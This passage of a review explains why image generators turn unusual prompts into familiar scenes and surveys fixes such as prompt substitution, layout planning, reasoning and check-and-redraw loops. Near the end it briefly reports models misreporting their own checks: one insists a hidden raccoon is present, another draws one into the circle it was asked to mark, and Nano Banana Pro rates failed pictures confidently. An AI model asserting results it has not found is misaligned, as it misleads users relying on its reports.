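| Direction an object faces | 158 | 78 | 49% |
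| Colour of an animal | 135 | 15 | 11% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 13 | 10% |
| Total | 936 | 426 | 46% |

The researchers say that these rates fit a preference for familiar arrangements, but the rates also include pictures that were unclear or badly drawn. A leg hidden behind another leg or a person facing halfway between two directions was enough for a picture to be rejected. For some edits, a language model also chose an object's new position to make the scene feel as unnatural as possible.

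Gemini was good at changing colours and shapes, but changed properties were the worst category for ten of the 13 models in Imagine-Bench. Most of those models were older and open, and GPT-4o, the strongest, also did well on changed properties. Editing may also be easier than generating a whole image, because a model asked to turn a pictured flamingo green already has the bird, its pose and its background, and needs to change only the colour.

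## Why does an unusual request turn into a familiar picture?

An older image generator asked for a clock at half past four usually draws the hands at ten past ten. Watch advertisements favour that time because the hands then frame the maker's name, so it is far more common online than any other. If the prompt asks for a wine glass filled to the brim, the glass tends to come out a third or half full, as in most photographs of wine. Captions do little to help, because people rarely write down the time on a clock, and "a full glass of wine" usually describes a normal pour.

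Users reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o generator could fill the glass when it launched in March 2025, although it still tended to set clocks to ten past ten. Examples that users shared from Google's Nano Banana Pro in November 2025 got both right, with a clock at 11:15 next to a glass filled to the brim. Selected examples don't give a success rate, though. Nano Banana Pro still failed most of the time on *GenOlympiad*'s hard precision prompts, which include instrument readings.

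Clocks and wine glasses are common, so a lack of pictures of them can't be the problem. In the ideal case, guidance with weight $w$ samples a picture $x$ for the prompt $y$ in proportion to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^{1+w}$. The odds of an unusual picture $u$ against a familiar one $f$ are then

$$\text{odds} = \frac{p(u)}{p(f)}\left(\frac{p(y \mid u)}{p(y \mid f)}\right)^{1+w}$$

The first ratio comes from the learned prior. The second is the model's estimate, learned from captions, of how much better the prompt fits the unusual picture. Suppose pictures of clocks at ten past ten are 200 times as common as pictures of clocks at half past four. If the model has learned that the words "half past four" are 20 times as likely to go with a picture of that time as with one of ten past ten, $w = 1$ gives odds of 2 to 1 for the right time. If captions taught it a factor of only 1.5, even strong guidance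 ($w = 6.5$, the usual setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5) gives odds of about 1 to 10.

### Scarce examples and common neighbours

*Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, FailureAtlas, that searches for the shortest prompts an image model fails on. It combines 758 kinds of thing with 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and actions. A language model first removes implausible pairs, so the remaining prompts are unusual at most.

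The image model draws 25 pictures for each prompt. For each picture, a vision-language model answers one multiple-choice question about the object and one about each attribute. A prompt fails if fewer than 80% of the answers match it. A prompt with one attribute gets 50 answers, so it fails if more than ten are wrong. The program then skips every longer prompt that builds on the failed one.

| Prompt | SD 1.5, tested | SD 1.5, failed | SDXL Turbo, tested | SDXL Turbo, failed |
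|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 758 | 162 (21%) | 758 | 91 (12%) |
| With one attribute | 134,816 | 113,418 (84%) | 150,170 | 108,111 (72%) |
| With two attributes | 303,893 | 133,850 (44%) | 889,487 | 331,740 (37%) |
| Total | 439,467 | 247,430 (56%) | 1,040,415 | 439,942 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo has more failures in total only because it passed more of the short prompts, so the program tested many more long ones.

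The totals probably include some mistakes by the judge, which agreed with people on 96% of objects but only about 85% of attributes. At those rates, it would give about five wrong answers out of 50 even if all 25 pictures were right, which is half the number that would count as a failure. A correct model could fail on attributes that the judge gets wrong especially often.

Chen and colleagues took a random sample of a million items from LAION-2B-en, part of the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The things and attributes that the model drew badly were less common in the sample on average. Many of the badly drawn objects were also rarer than the average object, but this is weaker evidence because a few very common objects raise the average above most others. The model also drew some fairly common things badly, such as badminton and sensors. The link between scarcity and failure is a correlation,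 and Chen and colleagues do not expect more data to fix every failure.

In these examples, failed pictures often show something similar to the request but more common. SDXL Turbo drew a paper airplane when asked for a paper helicopter, and a round cake when asked for an oval one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a pink tomato red, although it could draw a purple one. Purple tomatoes are also uncommon, so rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. Pink may fail more often because it is so close to the usual red.

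### Objects that vanish and colours that spread

Some errors arise when the image network combines the words of the prompt. The cross-attention weights at each location have a fixed total, so more weight on one word leaves less for the others. If the prompt is "a frog and a crown" and "frog" has little weight everywhere, the picture may show only a crown. Researchers call this concept neglect.

Models can also give a property to the wrong object, an error called attribute leakage. In "a red cup and a green plate", no rule ties "red" to the cup, and the text encoder mixes information between neighbouring words, so the vector for "plate" may include some information from "red". For example, DALL·E 3 made the violinist look Asian, like the guitarist beside her.

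*Attend-and-Excite* tackles neglect during sampling. Let $A_s(i)$ be the attention weight of the object word $s$ at location $i$, and let $S$ be the set of object words. The method calculates

$$L = \max_{s \in S}\left(1 - \max_i A_s(i)\right)$$

and shifts the half-finished latent in the direction that lowers $L$. The loss depends only on the most neglected word, so each shift helps the object that is most likely to disappear. Another method, SynGen, uses the grammar of the prompt to bring the attention maps of a noun and its adjectives together and to keep different objects apart.

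### A third object that nobody mentioned

Competition between the prompt's own words doesn't explain every failure. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and SDXL for "a tea cup of iced coke", and all three put the drink in a glass, which is how iced coke is usually served. The researchers call this failure latent concept misalignment, because a hidden third concept, the glass, replaces the tea cup that the prompt names.

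The researchers started with 50 pairs of concepts that had produced wrong pictures, and GPT-3.5 proposed similar ones, such as drinks in unusual containers or animals in unusual habitats. GPT-3.5 then wrote five prompts for each of 499 pairs, and image models generated four pictures per prompt. People judged all 20 pictures wrong for 272 pairs. The researchers attributed 173 of these cases to a hidden third concept and the rest to more familiar problems such as neglect.

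Attend-and-Excite hardly helped with the 173 pairs, perhaps because a glass is also a kind of cup. The word "cup" may already influence the right part of the picture, while "iced coke" determines the material. This would also explain why open models did well on CF-World's rare pairs, where the two objects could stand side by side. Iced coke and a tea cup are harder to combine because iced coke is strongly associated with a glass, which would take the tea cup's place.

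### The first steps settle on the common scene

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, asked Stable Diffusion 3 for flower-patterned animals of many species. The rarer the animal was in a large set of web images, the worse the pictures were. They then used the prompt "flower-patterned bear" for a few early steps of generation and switched to the intended animal for the rest. The model can easily draw this bear as a kind of stuffed toy, and starting with it considerably improved the pictures of the other animals.

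The weights were the same in both cases, so the model could already draw these rare combinations but seldom did so from the original prompt. *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models* supports this by showing that choosing suitable seeds can produce correct pictures of rare concepts. Both results fit the same-noise study, in which the coarse layout settled early. If the early steps settle on an ordinary scene, the later ones mostly add detail to it.

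Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, tested which ordinary scene a video diffusion model produces when it is asked for an unusual one. When prompted for "a rainbow at night", the Mochi model produced a rainbow in daylight, and for "a snowy beach" it produced a beach without snow. A language model then replaced the unusual part of each prompt with its most common counterpart, so the snowy beach became a tropical one. Videos generated from the rewritten prompts closely matched the failed videos. In these cases the model behaved almost as if the unusual word were missing.

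### How a model draws something it has never seen

A perfectly trained diffusion model could not draw anything new. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. For a finite set $D$ of training pictures, the ideal prediction pulls the noisy picture $x_t$ towards every training picture $v$ with the weight

$$W_t(v \mid x_t) = \frac{\mathcal{N}\left(x_t \mid \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v,\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)I\right)}{\sum_{v' \in D}\mathcal{N}\left(x_t \mid \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v',\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)I\right)}$$

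The weight of a training picture $v$ is the probability that $x_t$ began as $v$ before the program added noise. The closer $x_t$ comes to one training picture, the larger that picture's weight and the more strongly the process moves $x_t$ toward it, until the result is an exact copy. Any new picture must therefore come from the network's imperfect learning.

Kamb and Ganguli studied two limits of convolutional networks. Such a network predicts the noise at each point from only a small neighbourhood around it (locality), and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture (equivariance). They calculated the best possible prediction under both limits. This prediction matches each point separately to small patches from all the training pictures, so different parts of the new picture can draw on different training pictures. The result is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

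In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black picture and one all-white picture. An ideal model can draw only those two. A model that bases each pixel only on the 3 × 3 patch around it can draw any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its patch, and there are enormous numbers of these.

The theory predicts individual pictures from their starting noise. For the best-matching network on each of four sets of small images, the median $r^2$ between predicted and actual pictures was between 0.94 and 0.96. Networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, a familiar error that the theory also predicted. Late in the process, each point depends on only about five pixels around it, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

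These networks took no text prompts and had no attention layers. When Kamb and Ganguli tried the theory on a network with self-attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a model that only copies training pictures. The neighbourhoods were much larger early in the process than late. If the same is true of text-to-image models, the coarse arrangement has to resemble one from training, while textures and small parts can mix freely. That would make a dragon with unusual scales easier to generate than a horse riding an astronaut, but nobody has tested the theory on such prompts.

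*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to models that treat a picture as a grid of codes. If each cell of an $H \times W$ grid has $K$ possible codes and the model uses an $m \times m$ window, it matches patches from $K^{m^2}$ possibilities instead of whole pictures from $K^{HW}$. The copying returns as the window grows towards the full grid.

### Learning to combine known properties

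A text-to-image model also has to combine parts in the way the prompt specifies. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied when this ability appears in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. They trained small diffusion models on pictures of a single circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. The models received three digits instead of a sentence, so a text encoder could not cause any errors.

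In the basic experiment, the training set had 5,000 pictures from four of the eight combinations, the large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one property. For about ten epochs, or passes through the training data, nearly everything the model drew was red, the most common colour. By about the 20th epoch, it could draw objects that differ from the large red circle in two properties. Around the 40th, it suddenly became able to draw the small blue triangle, which differs in all three.

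Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple calculation. If the model has a probability $p$ of learning each basic ability in any one step, and a combination needs $n$ of them, the probability that it can draw the combination after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If a model has a 50% chance of having learned each of three abilities, it has a 12.5% chance of having learned all three. At 90% each, that chance rises to 73%. These figures assume that the abilities are independent and that the model never loses one it has learned.

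In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues tested what happens when one property always comes with another, as roundness does with soccer balls. Every small object in the training set was a triangle. When they asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles because it had not separated size from shape. Fine-tuning the model on one missing combination did not fix the problem, and in two of three cases it overwrote what the model had already learned.

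Okawa and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to large models. They did find a similar order of learning on photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour, although one combination appeared earlier than expected.

The form of the instructions also affects whether a model learns to combine things. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on rendered scenes with one to three objects, then asked them for more objects at given places. All the models used the same pictures and basic network.

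| What the model received | Most objects it could place |
|---|---|
| A grid marking every object | 7 |
| A list of every object's coordinates | 3 |
| A grid marking one object | 2 |
| A grid marking one object, with a local network | 9 |

In the last row, Bradley made each part of the picture depend only on nearby pixels and nearby instructions. This turned the least capable model into the best, which is strong evidence that locality helped cause the improvement.

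Locations are much simpler than sentences, however. A word like "watercolour" has to affect the whole picture, so a text-to-image model can't tie every word to one area. Bradley found that each part of an SDXL picture depended mainly on the area around it, but on more than a few of the words. The words were more clearly separated in the network's internal features, so SDXL may be able to combine a style with a subject even though the words aren't confined to particular places.

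### Starting from something easier to draw

If the early steps cause the trouble, a different prompt during those steps may help. For the tea cup, Zhao, Deng and colleagues built a method called MoCE on top of SDXL. MoCE uses GPT-3.5 to choose which concept to draw first. The image model starts with a prompt for that concept alone, here the tea cup, and receives the full prompt later. MoCE then uses CLIPScore to compare how well the picture matches each concept. If one dominates, MoCE changes when the prompt switches and generates the picture again.

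With MoCE, more than half of the 173 pairs had at least one correct picture out of 20, and a few had 16 or more. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers had chosen these pairs for having no correct pictures. A pair with a true success rate of 5% would fail 20 times in a row 36% of the time, and a second batch of 20 would probably contain a success. DALL·E 3 improved on the pairs about as much as MoCE did. The July 2024 versions of DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 3 still did badly on the plain tea-cup prompt. Elaborate prompts from GPT-4 helped DALL·E 3, but not reliably.

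CLIPScore is also a weak guide for this search. For "iced coke", it scored correct pictures with a tea cup lower than pictures with a glass, although people could see the coke in both.

Park and colleagues turned their bear experiment into a general method called R2F, for rare-to-frequent. A language model finds rare concepts in the prompt and replaces each with a common one that shares the unusual property, such as "furry dog" for "furry frog". The image model starts by alternating between the original prompt and the substitute. The language model also rates how much fine detail the property needs. With 50 steps, the alternation lasts for 5 steps at the lowest rating and 40 at the highest, because shape settles early and texture late.

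Park and colleagues support the method with a theorem about mixing two predictions:

$$\alpha\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_R) + (1-\alpha)\,\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_F)$$

Here $c_R$ is the rare prompt and $c_F$ the common one. The theorem treats a picture as a point with two coordinates, one for the property and one for the animal. In the example, the true furry frogs lie around (0, 0) with a spread of 1. The model's distribution for them has the right centre but a spread of 20 in furriness, because it was trained on so few examples. The furry dogs lie around (0, 10), and the model's distribution for them is exact. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the centre of the mixture moves to (0, 2), a little towards the dog, while the spread in furriness shrinks to about 2.2. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, falls from 19 to about 2.3 relative to the true frogs.

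The theorem assumes that the model is merely vague about the rare concept. It doesn't cover a model that confidently draws the wrong thing, such as a glass instead of a tea cup, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

The main test was RareBench, which has 40 prompts in each of eight categories. GPT-4o and human raters both scored how well the pictures matched the prompts, on a scale up to 100.

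| Category | SD 3, people | R2F, people | SD 3, GPT-4o | R2F, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property ("a hairy frog") | 66.9 | 86.3 | 49.4 | 89.4 |
| Shape | 79.0 | 80.6 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Texture | 62.7 | 71.5 | 53.1 | 81.9 |
| Action | 73.3 | 79.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Complex, one object | 70.8 | 75.6 | 65.0 | 72.5 |
| Several objects listed | 64.6 | 71.3 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Relation | 55.2 | 57.9 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
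| Complex, several objects | 63.5 | 67.3 | 70.0 | 73.8 |

R2F improved every category, by an average of 6.7 points in human ratings and 14.2 in GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o also chose the substitutes, which is a reason to trust the human ratings more. The gain was large for properties and small for shapes and relations, where suitable substitutes may be harder to find.

When GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts, Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 71.9 to 85.6 on actions, above R2F's 80.0, but fell from 76.3 to 65.6 on shapes. R2F produced a diamond-shaped durian, which none of the paraphrases did.

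Later researchers have tried to make the method more stable. *ADAPT* (2026) criticises R2F because GPT-4o's answers vary from one request to the next, and so do the resulting pictures. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026) uses a simpler pairing of rare and common phrases, and reports an average score of 66.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, compared with 62.1 for R2F.

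Kang and Zwicker do the opposite and push the video away from the familiar scene. Let $\Delta$ be the guidance push from the original prompt and $\Delta'$ a weaker push from the rewritten, ordinary one. At each step their method replaces $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta^* = \Delta - \lambda\,(\Delta' - \Delta)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is zero unless $\Delta' - \Delta$ points partly in the same direction as $\Delta$. Because Kang and Zwicker scale $\Delta'$ down, $\lambda$ can be nonzero only when the ordinary prompt changes the network's prediction more than the unusual one does. The correction grows towards the end of its active period, because applying it from the start spoiled the structure of the scene. They report improvements over ordinary guidance in all eight of their categories of unusual video.

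### Replacing one thing at a time

In *Replace in Translation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) start from the familiar picture and edit it. Their method, ELNP (explicit logical narrative prompt), uses the language model DeepSeek-R1 to find the most ordinary version of a scene and list the replacements that turn it into the requested one. ControlNet, an add-on that lets an image model follow the structure of an existing picture, then makes the replacements in the image's latent representation.

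For the prompt "A cat astronaut is riding a horse on the moon", the steps are:

1. The ordinary scene is "A man is riding a horse running on the grassland". The model draws this first, and it has seen many such pictures.
2. DeepSeek-R1 replaces the man with a human astronaut and the grassland with the moon. The new prompt is "A human astronaut is riding a horse running on the moon".
3. It replaces the human with a cat, which gives "A cat astronaut is riding a horse running on the moon".

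The rider is on the horse from the beginning, so the model never has to put a cat on a horse from scratch. The order also matters, because a human astronaut is a familiar figure and replacing the astronaut with a cat is then a small change.

After each step, the program uses a set of questions to check how many different things are in the picture and whether each required thing is there. If fewer than about 60% of the answers are positive, the program restores the previous latent and tries again. With four questions, one about the number and one each about the astronaut, the horse and the moon, three positive answers are enough, so a picture without the moon could pass. Li and colleagues chose a lenient threshold because a strict one could make the program loop endlessly.

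The method was tested on new combinations of objects from the tea-cup dataset, selected because a language model rated them least likely to appear together. The score is the average share of requested objects that appear in the picture.

| Model | Two objects | Three objects | Five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| MoCE | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
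| DALL·E 3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| SANA-1.6B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| ELNP | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 |

ELNP scores highest throughout, but its lead over SANA-1.6B is only two to five points. Its result on a mixed set of prompts is unclear because the score is 0.62 in the paper's table, one point ahead of SANA, but 0.80 in the text. The score also ignores how the objects relate to one another, so a cat standing next to a horse on the moon would count as fully correct whatever arrangement the prompt asked for.

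SDXL's score of 0.80 for two objects means that at least 60% of its pictures contained both, but it drew no correct pictures for the 173 pairs in the tea-cup study. The two studies used different scoring and different kinds of pairs. Li and colleagues looked for objects that seldom appear together, while the earlier study looked for pairs where a familiar third object replaces one of the two. The ELNP scores are therefore weak evidence of how well stepwise replacement would put iced coke in a tea cup or fill a wine glass to the brim.

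## Does planning before drawing remove the failures?

Planning, in which a language model works out the scene before an image network draws it, fixes some of the errors, mainly those where the system has to infer what the picture should contain. It helps less with counts and can introduce new stereotypes. Some systems also check the picture and redraw it if it is wrong.

For the prompt "four apples on a wooden table", the planner can list five boxes, one for the table and one for each apple. On a canvas 512 pixels wide, a table 344 pixels wide has room for a row of four apples, each 81 pixels wide. The image network then has to fill the boxes and no longer depends on the word "four" for the count.

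When a prompt changes a law of nature, the planner adds a consequence that the prompt leaves out. For "a ball in a room where gravity points upwards", it infers that the ball ends up on the ceiling and includes this in the prompt it passes on. A vision model can then check whether the ball in the picture touches the ceiling.

In Lei and colleagues' CF-World, only the explicit prompts state the outcome of the altered law, so comparing their scores with those for the implicit prompts gives a rough idea of how much deducing the outcome helps. With Gemini as the judge, stating the outcome closed only about 35% of the gap between the implicit prompts and the ordinary scenes, for both FLUX.2-dev and Nano Banana Pro. A planner may do better if it also finds a description that is easier to draw. BAGEL's reasoning step raised its score even on explicit prompts.

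### Layouts of boxes

In *LLM-grounded Diffusion*, Lian, Li and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-3.5 to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without training either model. Given instructions and seven worked examples, GPT-3.5 writes a bounding box and a short caption for each object, a caption for the background, and a list of things to leave out.

The program draws each object separately, strengthening the link between its caption and the locations inside its box. It then cuts the objects out and pastes them into a shared latent during the early denoising steps, when the layout forms. The remaining steps run without this constraint, so the objects can blend into the scene.

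In a test with 100 prompts per task, an object detector found the right number of objects in 39% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion alone. The table gives the accuracy of the layouts and of the pictures that different methods generated from such layouts.

| What the detector or program checked | Counts | Attributes | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layouts, before any drawing | 97% | 100% | 99% |
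| Pictures, MultiDiffusion | 30% | 42% | 36% |
| Pictures, BoxDiff | 32% | 55% | 62% |
| Pictures, GLIGEN | 57% | 57% | 45% |
| Pictures, Lian and colleagues' method | 62% | 65% | 79% |
| Pictures, the same method with GLIGEN | 86% | 69% | 67% |

The layouts were almost always right, so most of the errors came from the drawing. MultiDiffusion and BoxDiff did worse on counts than Stable Diffusion without a plan. They control what kind of object fills a region but not how many, so several boxes labeled "apple" may not produce several apples. A better planner didn't improve counts. GPT-4 got every layout right, but the best drawing method scored 84% on counts with GPT-4's layouts and 86% with GPT-3.5's.

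A correct layout can also be ambiguous. In one example, the boxes suited a small table seen from above, but the image model drew the table from the side, so the apples ended up off the table. Lian and colleagues fixed this by asking the language model for a side view. *LLMs Meet Multimodal Generation and Editing* (2024) describes a later system, *SLD*, in which the planner corrects mistakes automatically by adding, deleting or resizing boxes over several rounds.

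### Reasoning inside one model

A unified model can write the plan itself. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the autoregressive model Janus-Pro-7B to write a paragraph about the picture and then draw from both the prompt and the paragraph. The reward training used 6,786 prompts and no pictures.

The researchers also trained a version that draws without a plan, to find out how much the plan contributes. The first three rows of the table come from prompts that state everything, such as "a red dog and a yellow cat". The other rows come from WISE, a benchmark whose prompts describe a thing without naming it, so the model must work out what to draw.

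| Test | Janus-Pro | Trained, no plan | Trained, with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.636 | 0.775 | 0.813 |
| Shape | 0.353 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Texture | 0.494 | 0.745 | 0.724 |
| WISE, culture | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.560 |
| WISE, space and time | 0.423 | 0.473 | 0.586 |
| WISE, science | 0.347 | 0.390 | 0.463 |

When the prompt stated everything, most of the gain came from training the drawing step and the plan added little or nothing, whereas on WISE most of the gain came from the plan. The fully trained model improved on counting in another benchmark, from 0.73 to 0.81, but it wasn't tested there without a plan, so the training alone might explain the improvement.

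Prompting the original Janus-Pro, without further training, to plan before drawing hardly helped. For "three paintings and one knife", it wrote a plan that included all four objects but still drew an unsatisfactory picture.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ImageGen-CoT*, tested whether a model can pick up a pattern from examples. For instance, after "a leather-bound book" and "a leather apple", the right answer to "a box" is a leather box. Asking the unified model SEED-X to write out its reasoning before drawing raised its average score from 0.349 to 0.439. Fine-tuning it on written reasoning raised the score to 0.658, compared with 0.592 for fine-tuning on the correct pictures. The original model still did worse than the one fine-tuned on reasoning when it was given 16 seeds and credited if any picture was right, so more random attempts did not make up for failing to work out the pattern.

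The gain from planning varies greatly between models. *UReason* (2026) tested eight unified models on tasks such as drawing the page that a piece of HTML describes. None scored above 8.2% when drawing directly. Reasoning helped all eight, by between 0.4% for T2I-R1 and 19.2% for UniCoT-v2. On general prompts, which need less reasoning, *Unified Thinker* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Its separate reasoning module raised Qwen-Image-Edit's score from 73.8 to 78.1 out of 100.

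### Which parts of a plan reach the picture

A plan also makes the prompt longer and often names the thing to draw, and either might explain the gain. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, separated these effects by replacing BAGEL's plan with other texts while keeping the original prompt and seeds the same. A VLM judge scored the pictures for 215 WISE prompts from 0 to 2, and BAGEL averaged 0.87 without a plan.

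| Text in place of the plan | Average words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| General advice about photography | 139 | −0.05 |
| BAGEL's own plan | 131 | +0.40 |
| One sentence from the language model Qwen3-8B | 30 | +0.34 |
| The benchmark's description of the right answer | 37 | +0.64 |

Length alone did not help, and a single sentence from another model worked about as well as BAGEL's own plan. The benchmark's description scored highest, but two people who compared the results for 40 of the prompts saw almost no difference between it and BAGEL's plan. T2I-R1 and a version of SDXL that used Qwen3-8B as its planner showed the same pattern.

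Planning helped most where BAGEL had failed without a plan, at +0.61. Where it had already succeeded, the change was −0.07, which could be due to chance. The plan can also be wrong. When asked for a bird that stands for French heritage, BAGEL planned a spaniel in a palace.

SDXL's CLIP text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so much of the plan never reaches the image network. Cutting the plan off at that limit left 272 of 286 pictures byte-for-byte identical.

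Xu and colleagues also changed single details in the plans of three generators, and only colours reliably appeared in the pictures as written. Putting the same details in the user's prompt did no better, so the weakness lies in the generator. In a separate test on GenEval prompts, reasoning improved counting the least, although counting had the most room for improvement. This fits the counting experiments, in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made little use of large numbers even though its text encoders passed them on.

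### Thinking modes and prompt rewriters

In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI says that thinking mode, which uses reasoning and web search, can turn a basic request into a researched one. The card compares thinking mode with instant mode only on safety. On prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, 22.0% of the pictures from instant mode and 6.7% of those from thinking mode broke the rules before filtering. OpenAI explains that the thinking model tends to turn a harmful request into a harmless one. Planning can therefore change what a picture contains, but the card has no figures on counts or improbable scenes.

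In a test from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*, both modes correctly drew a horse riding an astronaut. However, the prompt repeated several times that the horse was the rider, so it already included much of what a planner would have worked out.

Hu and colleagues tested this more systematically in *GenOlympiad*, using the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures. The table shows the percentage of pictures that met every requirement, with two other commercial systems for comparison.

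| Category | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent computation | 5.6 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Text in the picture | 20.8 | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Quantity and precision | 5.2 | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Counterfactual instructions | 14.0 | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 10.1 | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 |

Latent computation covers prompts where the system has to calculate something, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can choose the faces, and the score on these prompts rose more than eightfold. Scores on quantity prompts also rose, but about three quarters of those pictures were still wrong. The score on counterfactual prompts, such as a football team celebrating its defeat, rose ten points.

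The spatial score fell, but with about 90 prompts per category the drop is only about five pictures, and the score with partial credit hardly changed. The results also depend on which model rewrites the prompts. PromptEnhancer-32B, which was made for this task, raised the overall score only from 14.9 to 15.1, compared with 33.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Checking and redrawing

A system can also repair mistakes after drawing. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), a verifier scores each picture against the prompt, and a critic decides whether to continue editing, go back to the previous picture, start again or stop. *COMFYCLAW* (2026) turns the prompt into a checklist and scores the picture by

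$$r = 0.6\,\frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{all requirements}} + 0.4\,\frac{\text{quality}}{10}$$

The loop stops when $r$ passes a threshold or the attempts run out, and it keeps the highest-scoring picture. Under this formula, an attractive picture with a wrong count can score as high as a less attractive one with the right count. A picture that fails one of five requirements but has a quality rating of 9 scores 0.84, the same as one that meets all five with a rating of 6.

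Any such loop is limited by its checker. Suppose each picture is right with probability $p$, and the checker accepts right pictures with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the program redraws until the checker accepts, the final picture is right with probability

$$P = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Take a hard prompt with $p = 0.1$ and a checker that judges both correct and incorrect pictures with 90% accuracy. The picture it accepts is correct with probability $P = 50\%$, after an average of 5.6 attempts. With 70% accuracy, $P$ falls to 21%.

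The way the system asks the question can make a difference this large. Hu and colleagues found that, on 117 hard questions, a vision model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time when it first marked the evidence in the picture, for example by drawing a box around each object.

Models that check their own work may do worse. Nano Banana Pro's reasoning summary ends with an evaluation of its picture, which occasionally leads to a second attempt. But *Banana100* (2026) reports that the evaluation is usually confident even when the picture completely fails to match the prompt.

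Willison (2026), in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, describes how expectations can mislead a model that is checking a picture. He asked an older OpenAI model for a crowded scene with a hidden raccoon. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the raccoon but insisted it was there, because an instruction card in the picture mentioned one. When someone asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in a picture where Willison had found none, it returned a version with a new raccoon inside the circle.

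### The planner's own stereotypes

A planner that fills in what the prompt leaves open can also choose a person's sex or race. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* tested eight models on prompts at four levels of detail, from "A botanist" to long descriptions that a language model wrote from such prompts. The pictures became more skewed as the prompts became more detailed. Specifying one trait could also bring in others. "A female civil engineer" often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

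The researchers decoded the language model's internal vectors for neutral prompts back into text to see what the model adds. The text often mentioned a person's sex, and its demographic details matched the people in the finished pictures 64% of the time. This correlation suggests that some demographic choices happen before the image network starts. Prompt revision also adds cultural clichés before that point.

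Language models don't seem to be a less biased source of these details than image models. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compared stories by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with photo-style pictures from the same companies' image models, and found bias about equally often in both. A planner that only places boxes avoids adding such details, but it doesn't change the image network's defaults, as Lian and colleagues acknowledge.

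The planning step can also help correct stereotyped defaults. In a method called FairPro, the language model first considers which stereotypes a prompt might trigger, then writes an instruction to vary only the traits that the user left open. If the prompt asks for a "female data engineer", for example, FairPro can vary her age and ethnicity but not her gender. FairPro reduced the skew in several models, and Qwen-Image's GenEval score fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. It added about 5% to Qwen-Image's computation.

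Different plans for the same prompt can also make the pictures more varied. Jiang and colleagues measured this with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains. For sets of ten, the score was 6.98 for Janus-Pro, 6.26 after training without a plan, and 8.20 after training with one. The prompts were mostly about objects, so the result may not hold for prompts about people.

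ChatGPT's thinking mode can draw up to eight pictures from one prompt, so its planner could in principle show different kinds of people across the set. Separate runs of the same prompt can't be coordinated this way. OpenAI has not published figures on whether the planner does this.
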